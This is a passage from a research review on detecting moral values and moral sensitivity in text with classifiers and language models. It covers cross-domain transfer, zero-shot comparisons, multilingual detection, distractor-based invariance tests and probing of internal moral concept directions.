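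Seed words beat ordinary BERT on the Twitter corpus, whichever of the other datasets BERT was trained on. This is surprising because Nguyen and colleagues found that similarity to seed words was barely better than guessing. The result is partly explained by the seed-word method assigning a value to every text, while BERT often assigns none to unfamiliar text. The F1 score here covers only the ten virtues and vices, so correctly assigning no value to a non-moral text earns no credit.

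The alignment method's gains have a similar weakness, because the method also gives more weight to rare values during training, which makes the classifier report them more readily. After training on Covid tweets, the classifier found 97 per cent of the Congress tweets that expressed authority, but only 12 per cent of its reports of authority were right. This means it flagged about 290 of the 370 test tweets to find 35 of the 36 that expressed authority. Its F1 score for authority was 0.21, and reporting authority for every tweet would have scored 0.18.

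Two of the Covid tweets in the study say almost the same thing: "Stay home stay safe" and "stay safe and stay home". Annotators labelled both as care. Ordinary BERT labelled both as non-moral, and BERT without the easy examples labelled one as fairness and the other as cheating. The aligned version and the seed-word method labelled both correctly. Two tweets are too few to establish an error rate, but no reader would see fairness in one and cheating in the other, since they differ mainly in the order of the phrases.

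*Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting* (2022) gives more weight to training texts whose language resembles that of the new source being classified. This weighting improved classification by up to 12.1 per cent across the Twitter topics and by up to 5.3 per cent on posts about Covid vaccines.

A classifier trained on tweets can miss almost every Reddit comment that expresses a given value. In *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025), classifiers trained on tweets found only 4 per cent of the Reddit comments that expressed care, and 1 to 2 per cent of those that expressed authority. Performance fell less in the other direction. A classifier trained on Reddit comments found 21 per cent of the tweets that expressed authority, and 44 per cent of the tweets it labelled as authority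 did express it. A classifier that finds so few examples may still have learned something useful, because it might score the right comments higher than others but rarely high enough to report them.

### Trained classifiers against zero-shot methods

If trained classifiers depend so much on familiar text, methods without task-specific training should do better on unfamiliar text. This idea motivated a 2024 study by Bulla and colleagues, who divided part of the Reddit corpus into comments on everyday life (3,472), US politics (3,949) and French politics (5,443). They trained a RoBERTa classifier on each part, tested it on the other two, and compared it with zero-shot GPT-3 and an entailment model. The labels were those chosen by a majority of annotators.

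Most of the comments are non-moral, so the scores need a baseline. Bulla and colleagues don't report one, but their label counts are enough to calculate it. Of the 5,443 French politics comments, 4,330 are non-moral. A program that always answered "non-moral" would have a precision of 4,330 / 5,443 = 0.80 and a recall of 1 for that label, giving an F1 of 0.89. Its F1 for every moral foundation would be zero.

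The overall score weights each label by its share of all labels. The published counts for French politics add up to 5,984, but the printed total is 5,802. The program's overall F1 would therefore be 0.89 × 4,330 / 5,984 = 0.64 using the sum, or 0.66 using the printed total. The next table gives this baseline with the published scores.

| Method | Everyday life | US politics | French politics |
|---|---|---|---|
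| Always "non-moral" (calculated) | 0.48 | 0.50 | About 0.65 |
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Entailment model, zero-shot | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa trained on everyday life | – | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa trained on US politics | 0.71 | – | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa trained on French politics | 0.75 | 0.68 | – |

On French politics, GPT-3 and the entailment model were only about four points better than a baseline that doesn't use the comment's text, and the classifier trained on comments about everyday life was no better than that baseline. For purity, GPT-3's F1 ranged from 0.07 to 0.12 across the three parts.

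The trained classifiers mostly scored higher than the zero-shot methods, contrary to what Bulla and colleagues expected. Each of the three classifiers was tested on the two parts of the data it wasn't trained on, for five foundations, which gives 30 comparisons. The trained classifier beat both zero-shot methods in 24 comparisons, tied for the best score in one, and lost to at least one zero-shot method in the other five. Bulla and colleagues write that the trained models were ahead on every foundation, which is true of the best trained model but not of each one. On French politics, the classifier trained on US politics scored 0.06 for authority and 0.05 for purity, compared with 0.21 and 0.07 for GPT-3.

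Some of what these classifiers learned carried over to another topic. The classifier trained on French politics had an F1 of 0.67 for care in comments on everyday life, compared with 0.54 for GPT-3. Words like "Macron" can't have helped it recognise care in a family quarrel, so it must have learned something more general. This could still be a set of words for suffering and kindness rather than a grasp of care itself.

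In July 2025, Skórski and Landowska similarly compared Claude Sonnet 4 with DeBERTa, a newer classifier. In this table, "familiar" means the classifier trained on the same corpus, and "unfamiliar" means it trained on the other one. The scores are F1, and Claude's are for a simple prompt.

| Value | Tweets: familiar | Tweets: unfamiliar | Tweets: Claude | Reddit: familiar | Reddit: unfamiliar | Reddit: Claude |
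|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Fairness | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Loyalty | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Authority | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sanctity | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The classifier's F1 fell on every value when the text came from an unfamiliar source. For loyalty, it dropped from 0.70 to 0.54 in tweets, and on Reddit the classifier did no better than Claude. It still clearly outperformed Claude on most of the other values.

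That lead doesn't show that the classifier understands values better than Claude. The classifier hadn't seen these texts before, but it had learned from labels made under the same rule, which counts a value as present if any annotator marked it.

The choice of thresholds may also have raised the classifier's scores. For loyalty on Reddit, the paper reports a false negative rate of 0.36 and a recall of 0.42. These should add up to one, so they probably come from different thresholds. If Skórski and Landowska chose the thresholds using the test labels, the scores overstate how well the classifier would work on a new source, where researchers have no such labels. This might also explain part of the contrast with the 2025 study in which classifiers trained on tweets found almost no care on Reddit.

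Both comparisons suggest that a classifier trained on labelled texts learns some cues that work elsewhere and some that don't. They are weaker evidence about prompted models, since GPT-3 dates from 2020 and Claude Sonnet 4 has several successors.

### Other languages and cultures

When a text is in a different language, nearly all the words a detector learned are missing. Machine translation can restore many of them, but people may also associate different things with the same value. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis‑Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) cites research on environmental protection, which people value in both Brazil and the United Kingdom. Brazilians tend to connect it with saving water and Britons with recycling. A detector that had learned from British texts to associate environmental protection with recycling could miss a Brazilian post about taking short showers, even in a perfect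 translation.

*ValuesML* describes the collection of news articles and party manifestos behind the Touché 2024 competition. Experts annotated the texts in nine languages. They all received the same training and guidelines, but their agreement on Schwartz's ten values ranged from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 to 0.70, depending on the language. Agreement was highest for Greek and French.

These differences make it hard to compare detectors across languages. If a detector scores lower in one language, it may be worse at that language, or the reference labels may be less consistent. The differences don't show that values are easier to recognise in Greek, because each language had its own texts and its own team.

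Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, built a detector for VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. They started with about 7.5 million public posts and worked in stages:

1. Filters removed advertising, automatic messages and posts by organisations.
2. One classifier picked out posts that expressed any value, and another picked out political posts. This left 1.1 million.
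3. GPT-4 labelled 20,000 of these posts five times for each of the ten Schwartz values. A value got a label of 1 if at least four of the five answers reported it, 0.6 if three did, and 0 otherwise.
4. They trained several classifiers on these labels. The best was XLM-RoBERTa-large, a model that had learned from text in many languages.

The classifier reproduced GPT-4's labels on new posts with an F1 of 0.71. When Milkova and Rudnev compared GPT-4's labels with the majority of three experts on 1,000 posts, the F1 was 0.53. GPT-4 did best on benevolence, at 0.75, and worst on power and hedonism, at 0.34. The experts also disagreed with each other, especially about conformity, and Milkova and Rudnev treat the experts' labels as a benchmark rather than the truth.

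GPT-4's most serious disagreements with the experts leaned towards openness to change. It chose that category for about 10 per cent of the posts that experts had assigned to conservation and about 10 per cent of those they had assigned to self-transcendence. When the experts chose openness to change, GPT-4 placed only about 4 per cent of the posts in any other region of the circle.

The examples suggest that GPT-4 responded to the language of self-improvement and personal reflection. Experts read "I follow a healthy lifestyle" as a wish for security, while GPT-4 apparently read it as a plan for self-improvement. In another post, which begins "I never betrayed anyone. You left," the experts saw an attachment to another person that GPT-4 missed. The negated word matters here because denying a betrayal is a way of claiming to have been loyal.

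An earlier stage of the project provides clearer evidence that a detector can respond to style. GPT-3.5 often reported values in advertising and stock inspirational messages, which sound as if they express values. Crowdworkers made different mistakes, missing values in posts about politics, pride in one's children and enjoyment of life. Both had an F1 of 0.65 against the experts. GPT-3.5's repeated answers agreed almost perfectly with each other (a kappa of 0.95, compared with 0.53 for the experts), but this consistency did not indicate accuracy.

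The tilt towards openness to change may not be specific to GPT-4. Chetvergov and colleagues found that 20 other models also overstated openness to change and understated conservation in Russian texts. Their texts differed from those given to GPT-4, since more than 80 per cent came from collections of messages on sensitive topics or rated as inappropriate. But neither study includes matching English texts, so the tilt could come from how the models process Russian, from a bias they show in any language, or from how the Russian texts were labelled.

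The VKontakte classifier learned this bias from GPT-4's labels, so it also overestimates openness to change. Milkova and Rudnev used the classifier to measure how common each value is across the 1.1 million posts, so their results probably overstate how much interest in novelty and independence Russian users express in their posts.

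## Whether irrelevant changes alter what models notice

Moving a detector to a new topic, source or language changes many things at once, so a drop in its score can have several causes. A more controlled test keeps the moral situation fixed and changes only a morally irrelevant detail, such as the weather. Researchers have mainly used such tests to measure the moral sensitivity of prompted language models, meaning their ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. These features are specific considerations, such as "the unpaid work falls on the women", rather than the names of moral foundations.

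### The invariance argument

The reasoning behind these tests has four steps:

1. A reader who tracks the morally relevant features of a situation reports the same features when only irrelevant material changes.
2. A particular change, such as an added sentence about the weather, is irrelevant.
3. A model reports different features after this change.
4. The model is therefore not reliably tracking the morally relevant features.

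Using this argument, researchers can find faults in a model without first deciding the right answer, which is useful in a field where annotators often disagree.

However, a shift counts against a model only if it is larger than the model's ordinary variation. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured that variation by asking four models who was at fault in 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Over three identical runs, the models' verdicts varied on 4 to 13 per cent of the posts. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail, altered 7.5 per cent of the verdicts, which is within that range. The edits may still have had a small effect, because a post counted as unstable if any of the three runs differed, while each edit had only one chance to change the verdict.

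It can also be hard to show that a change is irrelevant. Retelling the posts from another point of view altered 24.3 per cent of the verdicts, but a reader might reasonably trust a neutral account more than a first-person one. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. The new sentence reveals something about his attitude, though it adds no facts about the tea.

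Human behaviour doesn't settle which changes are relevant either. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) cites research in which people's judgements shifted with the framing of an outcome, its emotional salience and the closeness of the people involved. Closeness is arguably morally relevant, since people owe more to their children than to strangers. But framing is irrelevant, so people whose judgements shift with it fail the test applied to models.

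Finally, passing the test doesn't prove that a model is morally sensitive. A model that answered every case with "harm, fairness, honesty and autonomy" would pass without noticing anything. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) suspect that real models do something similar. They collected answers to six classic dilemmas from 13 models, and a judge model rated each answer on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to universal principles. The average rating ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61 across the dilemmas. This is weak evidence of a fixed template, because the stages describe the type of justification. Answers about a broken promise and a runaway trolley can both appeal to universal principles while picking out entirely different features.

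A test of moral sensitivity therefore also needs changes that *should* alter the answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) included both kinds. In one scenario, a customer asks a financial company's AI agent about its data policy, and the agent can either answer directly or send a link. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly almost every time, however the researchers worded the scenario. But it often still did so after they added that the internal documents contained errors and that the customer preferred the link. GPT-5.4's choices were unstable while both options were defensible, but it always chose correctly once the added information settled the matter.

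### Verdicts and features

A verdict can change without a change in the list of features, and vice versa, but researchers often treat the two changes as the same failure. A judge might list the same three considerations on two days but decide differently because they are closely balanced. Another might overlook one of the three on the second day and still reach the same decision because the other two were enough.

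Only the list bears directly on moral sensitivity. A model's verdict can change because the model notices different things, weighs the same things differently, or chooses almost at random. In the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed in 54 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for verdicts that only the other person was at fault. This suggests that many changes came from close calls.

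### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) scored five abilities separately: identifying the morally relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons for them, reaching a conclusion, and recognising what further information would help. Six language models and 22 members of the public answered questions about 12 short cases from earlier research. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one for each ability.

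These 12 cases contained few irrelevant details. In one, a technology reviewer must decide whether to criticise a product that could harm its users, and nearly every detail bears on the decision. For a second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 new cases with irrelevant details and without morally loaded language. In one of them, Ethan inspects a home for a cat rescue. The text mentions three thin children in threadbare clothes among irrelevant details such as recent rain, a passing train and barking dogs, and it contains no word like "neglect".

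The researchers estimated a coefficient β for each model, setting the human answers at zero. The chance that an assessor prefers the model's answer to the human one is 1 / (1 + e^−β), so a β of 0.33 means a 58 per cent chance. The table gives these chances for the task of identifying relevant features.

| Model | Tidy cases | Cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
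| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Four models did better than people on the tidy cases and none did worse, but on the new cases three did worse than people and none did better. Two of those three, Claude and Gemini, also did worse at weighing features. No model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues conclude that tidy cases overstate models' abilities because whoever wrote the cases has already picked out what matters.

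The results fit this explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The second set contains different cases, not rewritten versions of the first. The new cases included irrelevant details, avoided loaded wording and hadn't been published before, so models couldn't have already learned them. Any of these differences could have caused the drop. The people who wrote and judged the answers also changed between the experiments. Since every score is relative to the human answers, better human answers in the second experiment would lower the models' scores just as worse model answers would.

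The human standard was also higher than it sounds, because the researchers kept the best of several people's answers to each case but took each model's first answer. The assessors may not have been very discerning. They rated professional philosophers no higher than other people, and on average 73 per cent of them agreed on which of two answers was better. If eight people chose at random, an average of about 64 per cent would be in the majority.

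### Emotional distractors

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, came closer to testing the invariance argument by giving models the same case with and without added material. They borrowed the idea from psychology experiments in which a pleasant smell made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less so. Their distractors were 30 short texts and 30 images, each set split evenly into positive, neutral and negative. One positive text describes a leisurely breakfast with a newspaper, and a negative one describes a drunk man at a railway station grabbing "you" by the sleeve.

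They placed the texts before cases from three collections and recorded the probability a model gave each possible answer. The table covers two of the collections. In one, the model chooses between two actions, one clearly better, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. In the other, it judges whether someone's behaviour is good, acceptable or wrong.

| Model | Better action: no added text | Neutral text | Negative text | "Wrong": no added text | Neutral text | Negative text |
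|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 97.5% | 97.8% | 95.5% | 51.3% | 46.7% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 96.2% | 75.1% | 66.0% | 44.2% | 51.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 98.3% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 56.2% | 43.1% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 55.0% | 61.2% | 86.5% |

Llama's probability of choosing the better action fell by 30 percentage points after a negative text. A neutral text lowered it by 21 points, so most of the drop came from having any extra text rather than from its emotional tone. The other three models' choices barely changed in these clear cases. But all four models, including GPT-4.1, the only large model in the main tests, judged other people's behaviour much more harshly after a negative text. Images had similar but weaker effects in the tests of choosing an action. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not consistently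 help.

The way the researchers added the texts makes it less certain that they were irrelevant. The word "Later" linked each text to the case, and the models that had to choose an action were asked what "you" would do. This makes the case a continuation of the drunk man's story, so a model could take the question to be about what a person in a bad mood would probably do. Qwen3's written reasoning, which includes the words "maybe the user is in a bad mood", supports this reading. For judgements of other people, the story opened the system prompt, where developers usually tell a model what role to play. These models may have failed to separate what is right from what an upset person would do or say. That is a fault, but a different one from failing to notice what matters.

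The third collection came from the same Reddit forum and allowed a partial comparison of verdicts with features. After negative texts, Qwen3's average probability of clearing the post's author rose from 44 to 62 per cent. Yet when Shaw and colleagues used a classifier to score moral foundations in the models' explanations, the average scores typically changed by less than two points. However, five broad foundations are a crude summary of an explanation, and averages can hide changes that cancel out across posts.

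### MORPH-1K

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion than the 2025 study, with which it shares some authors. It introduced MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 cases written by GPT-5.4. Each case involves one or two of the ten virtues and vices from Moral Foundations Theory and is set in personal life, work, society at large, or dealings with outsiders.

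In one of them, the Patel family meets every New Year to divide up the care of its older members. Anika wants to pay an agency instead, partly because the ritual pressures the same women into unpaid work, while her father says it binds the family together. Eight models from early 2026 had to list all the morally relevant features of each case in its original form and in five altered ones:

- after a negative, neutral or positive text from the collection by Shaw and colleagues (three versions);
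- after an unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot;
- with irrelevant details inside the case itself, such as a ticking clock and a spoon tapping a glass.

Kilov and colleagues then compared each model's lists for the original and altered versions:

1. They collected three answers to each version and merged them into one list without duplicates.
2. An embedding model turned each feature into a vector.
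3. For each feature on one list, a program found the most similar feature on the other, using the cosine between their vectors.
4. It averaged these best matches.
5. It repeated the comparison in the other direction, because the lists can differ in length.

For a list *A* with *n* features and a list *B*, the score is

similarity(*A* → *B*) = (1 / *n*) × sum over each *a* in *A* of the highest cosine(*a*, *b*) for any *b* in *B*

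Suppose a model lists three features for the original Patel case and three for the altered one. The cosines in this table are invented.

| Original list | Obligation to older relatives | Unequal burden on women | Anika's work as a nurse | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to care for ageing family | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Unpaid work falls on the women | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
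| Respect for family tradition | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The similarity from the original list to the altered one is (0.92 + 0.90 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.84. In the other direction, the best matches are 0.92, 0.90 and 0.64, which average 0.82.

To find out what a low score looks like, the researchers also compared each model's answers within 500 pairs of unrelated cases. They call the average score for these pairs the model's floor.

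| Model | Original and altered versions | Unrelated cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.17 |

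Every model stayed well above its floor in every condition. The number of features changed significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and condition, but Kilov and colleagues argue that the content stayed the same and that the added material mostly affected how finely the models divided it up.

### How much a similarity of 0.85 shows

Scoring above the floor shows only that a model's two answers are more alike than its answers to two unrelated stories. Any two summaries of the Patel case would probably score above it, whether or not they picked out what matters morally.

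In the invented example, the altered list omits respect for tradition, one of the central issues in the case, and adds a feature of doubtful relevance. It still scores 0.84 and 0.82, within the range of the real results. Omitting a feature lowers the average only a little because the feature is still given partial credit for its closest match on the other list. Merging three answers also hides some instability, since a feature that appears in only one of them still makes the list.

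A score of 0.85 could equally mean that a model kept every feature and only reworded it. Comparing two sets of answers to the same original case would help to tell these possibilities apart, but the paper reports no such comparison. The added material would have had no measurable effect if repeated answers to the original also scored 0.85, but a substantial effect if they scored 0.95.

Much of the shortfall from 1 is probably ordinary variation in wording, and some indirect evidence supports this. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.845 and 0.858 in every condition, whether the addition was a picnic, a drunk man, a chat about something else or a ticking clock. The other models' scores varied similarly little. If the additions were distorting the models' answers, one would expect some kinds to lower the scores more than others.

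The floors also partly address the worry about templates. Kilov and colleagues concede that a model that gave a generic answer to every case would look perfectly invariant, and they recommend checking the quality of some answers separately. But such a model would also give nearly the same list for unrelated cases, so its floor would be close to its main score. The gaps of 0.16 to 0.28 show that the answers did depend on the case, but not that they were right. For evidence of that, the researchers rely on earlier studies that compared models with people on clear cases. Those studies mostly tested older models, and none used these 1,000 cases.

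To address the concern that their measure is too coarse to detect failure, the researchers tested Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a 2024 model with only half a billion parameters. It scored much lower, with several conditions at or below the average floor of 0.61, so the measure can detect a severe failure. But a model this small may struggle to produce a sensible list even for the original case, so its low scores are weak evidence that the measure would catch a capable model that overlooks one important feature in five. Deliberately deleting features from good answers would test this directly. The researchers accept that the changes in the number of features could reflect moral shifts that their measure misses.

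The selection of cases may also have made the task easier. The themes came from the eMFD, the word list based on news annotations, and cases had to reach a minimum score on it. The researchers then preferred the highest-scoring cases of each type, so the chosen cases contain overt moral vocabulary. The last sentence of the Patel case describes Anika's choice with the words "respecting", "obligation" and "loyalty", which name two of the main considerations outright. A model could find these considerations by picking out the moral words, since the details about the clock and the spoon contain none.

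The distractor texts and chat histories were also easy to ignore, because they came before the question "What are the morally relevant features in the following story?", which marks where the relevant text begins. Only the version with added details required the model to separate relevant from irrelevant facts within the story. Two experts reviewed 30 of these versions and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. But one addition to the Patel case is that Anika works as a nurse, which seems relevant to who should care for her relatives. A model that included this in its list would get a lower similarity score for a reasonable answer.

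### Reconciling the results

The results from MORPH-1K and from Shaw and colleagues are compatible if irrelevant text affects a model's verdict more than its list of features. Both studies used the same 30 distractor texts, but one measured choices and judgements and the other measured lists. Their models also differed greatly in size, so it might instead be that newer models are no longer affected by irrelevant text.

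Libert and colleagues tested nine models, three of which were also in MORPH-1K, and their results are evidence against this suspicion. They put each model in charge of a decision, such as whether to act on a chemical leak before a legal review, and ran five wordings of each scenario 100 times. With the stakes held constant, rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 97 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 86 for GLM 5.1 and 55 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. In MORPH-1K, the same three models had feature lists with a similarity of at least 0.82.

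These are each model's worst results, from scenarios designed so that either choice was defensible. Verdicts can be much steadier on a more ordinary mix of cases. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five recent models on ten pairs of reworded cases, and each model gave both versions the same verdict in nine or ten pairs. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the contrast suggests that rewording matters most when a decision is already close. Nobody has yet measured verdicts and feature lists on the same cases, so the idea that models identify the same features but reach different verdicts is still inferred from separate experiments.

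It also doesn't explain the 2025 study, in which models did worse than people at identifying the features themselves. Progress between model generations may explain some of the difference, since all six models in that study are at least a generation older than the ones in MORPH-1K. The measures also differ. People choosing the better of two answers can penalise a model for missing the thin children in Ethan's case, whereas the same omission would count as stable in MORPH-1K if the model made it both times.

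Wording could matter just as much. The 2025 cases had their morally loaded language removed, while the 2026 cases were selected for having plenty of it. If models find relevant facts partly by looking for moral words, they would do better on the Patel case than on Ethan's, even if their ability were the same. Researchers could test this with few changes to MORPH-1K by removing the moral vocabulary from each case, starting with the last sentence about the Patels, and giving the cases to the models again.

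## Whether models represent moral concepts internally

The tests described so far compare a model's answers to different texts. Researchers can also look for moral concepts inside a model, in the numbers it computes between receiving a text and giving an answer. A model that only matched words like "obligation" and a model with a more general concept of duty might list the same features of the Patel case, but they would probably process the text differently.

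### Activations and concept directions

A language model's activations are the vectors it computes for each token at each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Many studies use the last token's activation to represent the whole text, because the model has processed the rest of the text by then.

A concept direction is a direction in this space along which texts with a given concept differ from texts without it. The simplest way to find one is to subtract one average from another. Let *a*₁ to *a*ₙ be a layer's activations for texts that concern care, and *b*₁ to *b*ₘ its activations for texts that don't:

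*d* = (*a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ) / *n* − (*b*₁ + … + *b*ₘ) / *m*

Dividing *d* by its length gives a direction *v* of length 1. A new text with activation *h* gets the score *v* · *h*, which measures how far *h* lies along *v*.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Texts about care average (5, 6), and texts about harmless breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant, average (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction, the care average scores 7.8 and the convention average scores 2.8, so the halfway point is 5.3.

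| Text | Activation (invented) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "They left the dog in the snow all night" | (4, 5) | 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 |
| "Ice cream sales suffer in winter" | (5, 1) | 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8 |

This direction puts the snow sentence on the care side, although it contains no moral words, and the ice cream sentence on the other side. A direction that tracked only the word "suffer" would do the reverse.

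Another way to find a direction is to train a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets of activations apart, then use its weights as the direction.

Researchers can also change an activation, which is called steering. They add a multiple of the direction to the activation and let the model continue its calculation from there. Adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the ice cream sentence's activation gives (6.2, 2.6) and raises its score from 3.8 to 5.8, past the halfway point. If the model's answer changes too, the direction has some influence on what the model does.

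### Reading a concept off and using it

Studies of activations can support three separate claims about a concept such as loyalty:

- Researchers can read loyalty off the activations. To test this, they check whether a direction or probe separates texts that it was not built from.
- The model uses this information for something. To test this, they change the activations and check whether the model's output changes.
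- The model uses this information when it labels texts. To test this, they change the activations while the model is labelling texts and check whether the labels change.

Researchers can read information inside a model that doesn't affect the answer they are studying. In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz wrote sympathetic and condemning versions of 100 dilemmas from the fictional worlds of *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. They gave both versions to two forms of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. The base model had only learned to predict text, and the other had further training to follow instructions.

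| | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe at telling sympathetic from condemning versions | 92% | 97% |
| Shift towards "Yes, the actions are justified" in the sympathetic version | 0.04 | 12.18 |

The shift is the change in the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" before it converts them into probabilities. The framing was almost equally easy to detect in both models, but it changed only the instruction-tuned model's verdicts. Konrad and colleagues then copied activations from one version of a dilemma into the model as it processed the other. In the instruction-tuned model, copying from the condemning version at one middle layer moved the answer 89 per cent of the way to the condemning verdict. Copying in the other direction moved it 52 per cent of the way. These figures cover the 83 dilemmas where the two verdicts differed enough to measure.

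The paper's title slightly overstates the result for the base model. The experiment shows only that the framing did not affect the model's choice between "Yes" and "No". A base model continues text instead of answering questions, so it may well use a sympathetic framing to continue the story sympathetically.

### From one moral direction to several languages

The first work on moral directions looked for a single line between right and wrong. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and converted the questions into vectors with a version of BERT trained to represent whole sentences. They then used principal component analysis to find the line along which the vectors varied most. This line accounted for 26 per cent of the variation and ran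 roughly from things one shouldn't do to things one should.

Phrases' positions on this line correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 crowdworkers. All scores in the table run from −1 (wrong, or everyone said no) to 1 (right, or everyone said yes).

| Phrase | BERT | Students | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
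| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The positive score for "killing time" shows that the direction wasn't responding only to the word "killing". But the direction depended on the choice of verbs. Schramowski and colleagues had picked verbs that earlier research had rated as positive, negative or in between, so it isn't surprising that the verbs differed mainly in how good or bad they were. With randomly chosen verbs, the correlation with human answers was moderate at best. A single direction also can't distinguish cruelty from betrayal, which a detector of moral values needs to do. Schramowski and colleagues state that they are not trying to show that models "understand" morality.

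*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2023) repeated the procedure in Arabic, Czech, German, English and Chinese. After extra training on comparing the meanings of sentences, one multilingual model, XLM-R, produced scores that correlated with the original human answers at 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the language. Without that training, averaging the model's token vectors gave correlations between −0.30 and 0.10. The extra training may have made an existing direction easier to find or helped create one.

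The scores were much less reliable on film subtitles. XLM-R scored *Pures Gift*, German for "pure poison", at 0.65, probably because *Gift* looks like the English word "gift". It scored "I'll strangle you!" at −0.62 in English and 0.90 in German. Hämmerl and colleagues looked for the sentences whose scores differed most between languages or models, so these examples don't show how common such errors are. But they do show that a direction's scores can closely match people's judgments on short phrases and still depend heavily on single words.

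Negation was another problem, so when the researchers applied their models to a moral foundations questionnaire, they had to remove "not" and "never" from some items and reverse the scores. The differences between languages also did not match the differences between people in the corresponding countries. More recently, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Straight and Narrow* that the moral directions for English and Chinese overlap but are not identical.

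### Five foundations in 14 models

The most extensive search for separate moral foundations is by Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in January 2026. The revised version covers 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and the instruction-tuned version of each. The test had five steps:

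1. They started with one-sentence scenarios that psychologists had written to illustrate the breach of a foundation, and GPT-5 mini wrote more. This gave 216 to 242 scenarios per foundation. In one about care, a girl smirks when a stranger drops a phone on a train.
2. They assembled 216 similar scenarios about breaches of social convention as a control.
3. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for the convention scenarios from the average for each foundation.
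4. They took comments from the Reddit corpus by Trager and colleagues, keeping only those with a single label and high confidence, and scored each comment along the five directions.
5. They measured how far the scores of comments with a given foundation differed from those of a comparison group.

Breaches of convention are a good control because they, like cruelty, involve someone behaving badly or oddly. A direction that compared cruelty with neutral sentences might detect only that shared feature. The directions were built without the Reddit comments, so the test shows whether they carry over from tidy scenarios to ordinary writing.

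All five foundations were separable from the comparison group in all seven base models. These models had not been trained to follow instructions or match human preferences, so their moral directions must come from learning to predict text. Later training made care more separable in the smaller Llama model and sanctity more separable in Mistral, but made all five foundations less separable in the smallest Qwen model.

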